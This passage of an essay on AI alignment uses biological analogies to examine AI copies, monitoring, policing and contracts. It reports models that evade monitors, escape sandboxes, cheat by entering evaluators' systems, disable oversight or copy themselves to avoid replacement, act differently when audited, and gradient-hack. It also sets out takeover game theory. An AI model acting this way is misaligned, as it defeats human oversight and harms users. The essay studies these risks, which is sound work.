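Copies can also share a goal that conflicts with the interests of the people they work with. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of a model that its developer trained to get customers to renew their contracts, and each copy values a renewal equally, whichever copy wins it. The copies have no reason to compete or hide information from each other, so managers see a team that works together unusually well. But if exaggerating the team's results makes the company more likely to renew, every copy has a reason to exaggerate.

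If relatedness applied to a team of people and AI copies, it would be 1 between any two copies and 0 between a copy and a person. The Cape honeybee clone is in much the same position in the colonies it invades. Harmony among the copies is therefore no evidence that they are aligned with the people they work with, and it could make a conflict harder for those people to win.

Disagreement among members gives human organisations some protection against wrongdoing. If 1,000 guards receive an illegal order and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse, and some may alert the public. If the guards were copies that always reacted identically, there would be a 95% chance that nobody refused. Vaid's agents were copies, but they often made different choices in the same situation. Even so, a single accepted cheat led nearly all of them to break the rule.

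Using more copies as monitors may not solve the problem. In Mohseni's model, selfish AI variants, which keep resources for themselves, spread unless their expected loss from being caught is greater than what aligned variants give to people. Suppose aligned variants give people 25% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 80% of what they have. The expected loss is then 40%, so selfish variants decline. But if the monitors come from the same AI population and half of them are selfish too, the expected loss falls to 20%, and selfish variants spread.

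Vaid's reviewer shows that a copy can be a strict monitor when an agent cheats because of the task it was given. If training had given every copy the same hidden goal, a reviewer from the same model might share that goal and approve the others' work. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. A company could do this by using people or a model with different training.

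## Which of these mechanisms could work between people and AI

Choosing monitors from outside the population they watch is a form of policing. The biological cases offer four other mechanisms: near-identity, shared fate, a fair lottery and the loss of independent reproduction. None of them arises by itself between people and AI, so somebody would have to build and maintain each one. Developers can also train an AI's goals directly, which was never possible in evolution.

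### Training goals directly

Evolution changes interests only through reproduction. If a symbiont gains by harming its host, that individual's interests can't be changed, and a better arrangement may take thousands of generations to evolve. A developer whose AI misleads customers can retrain it within weeks. If the training works, it removes the conflict even though the AI and the customers share no genes and don't reproduce together.

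*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares setting an AI's reward to allocating property rights. A shop owner who wants a manager to care about the shop's future can give her a share of the business. The share changes what the manager earns, but she may still prefer to go home early. Training can go further and change what an AI tries to do.

But a developer chooses the reward, and the AI may learn a different goal from the one the developer intended. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes an AI trained to race a boat in a video game. It earned points for hitting objects along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same objects and never finished the race. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. Another AI learned to collect apples, along with shields that protected it from monsters, and it kept collecting shields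 in a world without monsters.

Recent failures have been more serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents went beyond their task and acted against real people in a few runs. In another test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model trying to cheat ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum estimates because its monitor may miss some cases.

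These tests put models under unusual pressure, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would meet such behaviour, but they show that training can't yet guarantee an AI's goals. Even perfect training would give the AI the goals its developer chose, which might differ from its user's.

### What each mechanism would need

| Mechanism | Equivalent between people and AI | Who would maintain it | What would break it | Who gives up power |
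|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identity | An AI that wants what its user wants | Developers | Faulty training, or updates that serve someone else | The AI and its developer |
| Shared fate | A company or AI that loses whenever its user does | Courts and regulators | Profits from other users that cover the loss | Mainly the company |
| Fair lottery | A random draw among AI versions that pass a safety test | Developers or a regulator | Versions that influence the draw, or companies that abandon it | Developers |
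| Policing by many | Checks by people, other AI systems and courts | All of them | An AI that can evade or overpower them | The AI, while the checks work |
| Loss of independent reproduction | An AI that can't copy, run or update itself | Whoever controls the model and its computers | Theft, escape, or people handing these jobs to AI | The AI, and users who depend on the owner |

Near-identity would require more than copying a person's tastes, since two brothers who both love cake can still fight over the last slice. An AI would have to want its user to have the cake, and adjust its aims when she changed her mind. Regular resets to a tested version, as in Shulman's superorganisms, could stop those aims from drifting, but the AI would lose what it had learned about its user.

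Shared fate works only on a party that has something to lose. A company does, so a court can make it pay for the harm its AI causes. An AI has something to lose only if it has goals that its shutdown would frustrate, and such goals are dangerous. Salib and Goldstein describe tests in which some models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to other computers after learning that developers would replace them with systems with different goals. An AI that feared its user's death might also resist her attempts to switch it off, so it seems safer to tie the company's fate to the user's.

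Even then, shared fate would work mostly by encouraging policing, as it does in Ågren and colleagues' model of early replicators. A company that had to pay for its AI's mistakes would have a reason to look for them.

The lottery is the hardest mechanism to transfer. A person and an AI don't compete for a single place the way two versions of a gene do in meiosis, and settling each disagreement by coin toss would let the AI decide half of them. A lottery makes more sense between versions of an AI. If a company keeps whichever of ten versions its users like most, flattery helps a version survive. Drawing at random from the versions that pass a safety test would remove that advantage. But the company might lose customers to a rival that kept its most popular version, so a regulator would probably have to impose the lottery on both companies.

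Loss of independent reproduction is closest to what exists now, since companies own their models and decide when to copy or retrain them. As with mitochondria, this control limits the damage a partner can do but does not change its interests. It also gives power to the company rather than the user. Salib and Goldstein would keep the restriction on copying even for AI systems with legal rights, because software can copy itself so quickly that they could soon vastly outnumber people.

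*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes the opposite, that advanced AI should own its weights and the computers it needs, because such an AI's main reason to seize power is that humans can turn it off. Ownership would remove that motive. But if the AI had any other reason to harm people, they would have lost their best way of stopping it. The proposal relies partly on many separate AI systems policing each other, without people taking part in the policing.

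### Why policing fails when the policed party outgrows its police

The bobtail squid takes its light-producing bacteria from the sea. Ågren and colleagues report that the squid's policing eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour among these bacteria, and they conclude that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single individual.

The squid has two advantages that people may lack. It needs one simple thing from its bacteria, light, which a bacterium can't easily fake. A user can similarly see whether a robot has washed the dishes, but she may never find out whether an AI gave her the best financial advice. The squid is also much more powerful than its bacteria, and according to the review, such differences in power make enforcement easier.

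Biological police can also keep up with the parties they police, because both evolve. In one butterfly species, a gene that stops the bacterium *Wolbachia* from killing males took only a few generations to spread. AI models, however, now improve much faster than the institutions that oversee them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee advanced models.

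Monitors can watch an AI's actions and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this reasoning a useful but possibly fragile source of evidence and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

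凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) cites the report's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

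In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

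These figures measure what models can do when asked, with their safeguards off, and not how often they would try it unprompted. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, people would rely more on training just as it became harder to check whether the training had worked.

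Better detection may not be enough if the AI also grows more powerful. Suppose an AI gains 100 from breaking a rule unnoticed and loses 300 if monitors catch it. It can expect to lose by breaking the rule once monitors catch more than a quarter of violations. Now suppose a stronger AI could gain 600, and people could make it lose only 200. Monitors would then have to catch more than three-quarters of violations, and a stronger AI is probably harder to catch.

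Developers can use AI monitors that improve along with the models they watch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. But people would then have to oversee the monitors, which they couldn't do if the monitors' abilities had also surpassed their own.

People might eventually be unable to impose any penalty that matters to an AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humans can't enforce a cooperative arrangement once AI surpasses them. AI might then police people instead, because a powerful AI could restrain them as easily as the squid restrains its bacteria.

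### Two comparisons from biology

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, have also looked for precedents in biology, comparing people to genes and AI to brains. Genes can't see or plan, and they change only over generations, yet they build brains that learn within seconds. Motives such as hunger, fear and affection still mostly lead those brains to act in ways that help pass on the genes.

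These writers suggest that many specific motives may work better than a single overall goal. More worryingly, they point out that evolution arrived at those motives by trial and error, and organisms with unsuccessful motives died. People may not be able to recover from many failures with a very powerful AI.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers can test and retrain an AI, whereas genes can't inspect or correct a brain. But it is too optimistic in another, because a brain can't survive outside its body and so shares the fate of the genes that built it, whereas an AI could keep running on other computers after its developer had gone.

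Other writers compare meiotic drive to "gradient hacking". Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. In gradient hacking, a model or part of one would influence this process to protect itself from change. For example, a model that detected it was in training might behave as its developers wanted so that they left its real goals alone. A meiotic driver similarly exploits the process that normally gives it and its rivals an equal chance of being inherited.

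The resemblance is weaker in how the two would spread. A driver spreads by leaving extra copies of itself, but a model's weights don't reproduce. Gradient descent adjusts them together according to their effect on the model's errors, so it tends to weaken a part that makes performance worse. To persist, a part would have to be useful or have effects that don't show up in those errors.

Suppression also works differently in genomes and models. Most of a genome benefits from stopping a driver, but the other weights in a model don't benefit from exposing a gradient hacker. Meiosis reshuffles genes in every generation, so a selfish gene doesn't usually stay in the same combination of genes for long. Gradient descent has no such step, and without either check, developers have to find a gradient hacker themselves.

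### Four tests for a takeover

To tell whether a person and an AI have merged their interests or one has lost, we can ask four questions:

1. Who controls copying and updating?
2. Can the weaker side leave?
3. Whose aims win when the two sides disagree?
4. Does each side lose when the other is harmed?

Suppose Ruth has a household assistant that buys her food, pays her bills and chooses her electricity supplier. The company behind it earns commission from some suppliers. Researchers set up 20 choices in which the best option for Ruth is not the most profitable one for the company. They run each choice twice, once with an obvious audit under way and once with no sign of one. The table shows invented results for three assistants.

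| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ruth refuse an update? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time she needs to switch to a rival | One afternoon | One afternoon | Six weeks |
| Choices in her favour during an obvious audit | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Choices in her favour with no sign of an audit | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Company's loss if the assistant costs Ruth $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $240 |
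| Likely verdict | Aligned interests | Suppressed conflict | Takeover by the company |

Ruth might be equally happy with all three assistants. When the cheapest supplier also pays the company the most commission, they all pick it. They choose differently only when her interests and the company's diverge.

Assistant B serves Ruth because auditors check it. If the audits stopped, she would start to lose money, though she could still leave. She is already losing money with Assistant C, and moving her records, payments and door locks to another service would take weeks. The company risks only her $240 annual subscription, so it can afford to treat her badly.

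No single answer is enough to settle this. A liver cell can't leave the body either, and it has no conflict with the body. Two sides that would both suffer if they separated can still be in conflict, because symbionts that can't live without their hosts may still exploit them. Being unable to leave matters most when the two sides' aims differ and the other side also gets its way.

The comparison between A and B depends on the assistant not recognising a hidden test. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. Assistant A might therefore be a version of B that is better at spotting researchers. To check, the researchers could compare a year of Ruth's real bills with the best prices available at the time.

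We can also use the first question to tell who has taken over. In all three cases the company controls copying and updating, so Assistant C has not taken over Ruth's household on its own behalf. That could change if the company let the assistant write and install its own updates without review.

The assistant can't leave or refuse an update, and the company can retrain it after any disagreement. If the assistant had interests of its own, this would look like a takeover. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) judge that current language models don't meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, the legal status of human beings, but think future systems might.

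### Agreements instead of a merger

Ruth and the company don't need the same aims if she can enforce a contract. The company could promise to repay her losses, let her take her records elsewhere and allow independent audits. Salib and Goldstein propose extending this approach to advanced AI systems whose goals differ from ours, by letting them make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can.

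They start with a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack, meaning to destroy or permanently disempower the other side:

| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People don't attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving the AI a right not to be shut down would be enough. People would lose a lot by honouring that right, so the AI would expect them to break their word.

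Ordinary trade is easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both have more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, and neither would have done better by attacking at the start. Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith violence today.

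The model ignores discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed to make trading better than attacking. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. An AI might discount the future heavily if it expected its developer to replace it within months.

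Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows that, in its model, conflict is the only stable outcome when an AI expects at least as much from confrontation as from peace.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. The argument fails if the AI has so much computing power that its time is never scarce, or if it would rather take the energy people need to live than trade with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts would not protect people from an AI that powerful. Contracts rely on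 courts, which are a form of policing, so they fail at much the same point as other policing does.

They would therefore attach conditions to the rights. An AI would have no right to copy or improve itself freely, and it might have to report how it used its computers. People could also keep an off-switch. Alexander and Simon point out that a state can already dissolve a corporation, so an AI with only corporate rights would pose no new problem. They argue that US law could require an off-switch even for an AI with a right to continued existence, as long as the switch only suspended the system and saved its weights and memory. Quarantine similarly restricts people's freedom without ending their lives.

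Under current law, a company owns its AI and can take anything the AI earns, so the AI can't make a binding agreement with anyone. Changing the law would be a large step, and it would bring little benefit if developers could reliably train AI to share its users' aims. The case for staying separate gets stronger as training gets less reliable, because a merger would give an AI with different aims closer access to its user's money, decisions or brain, and make it harder for the user to leave.
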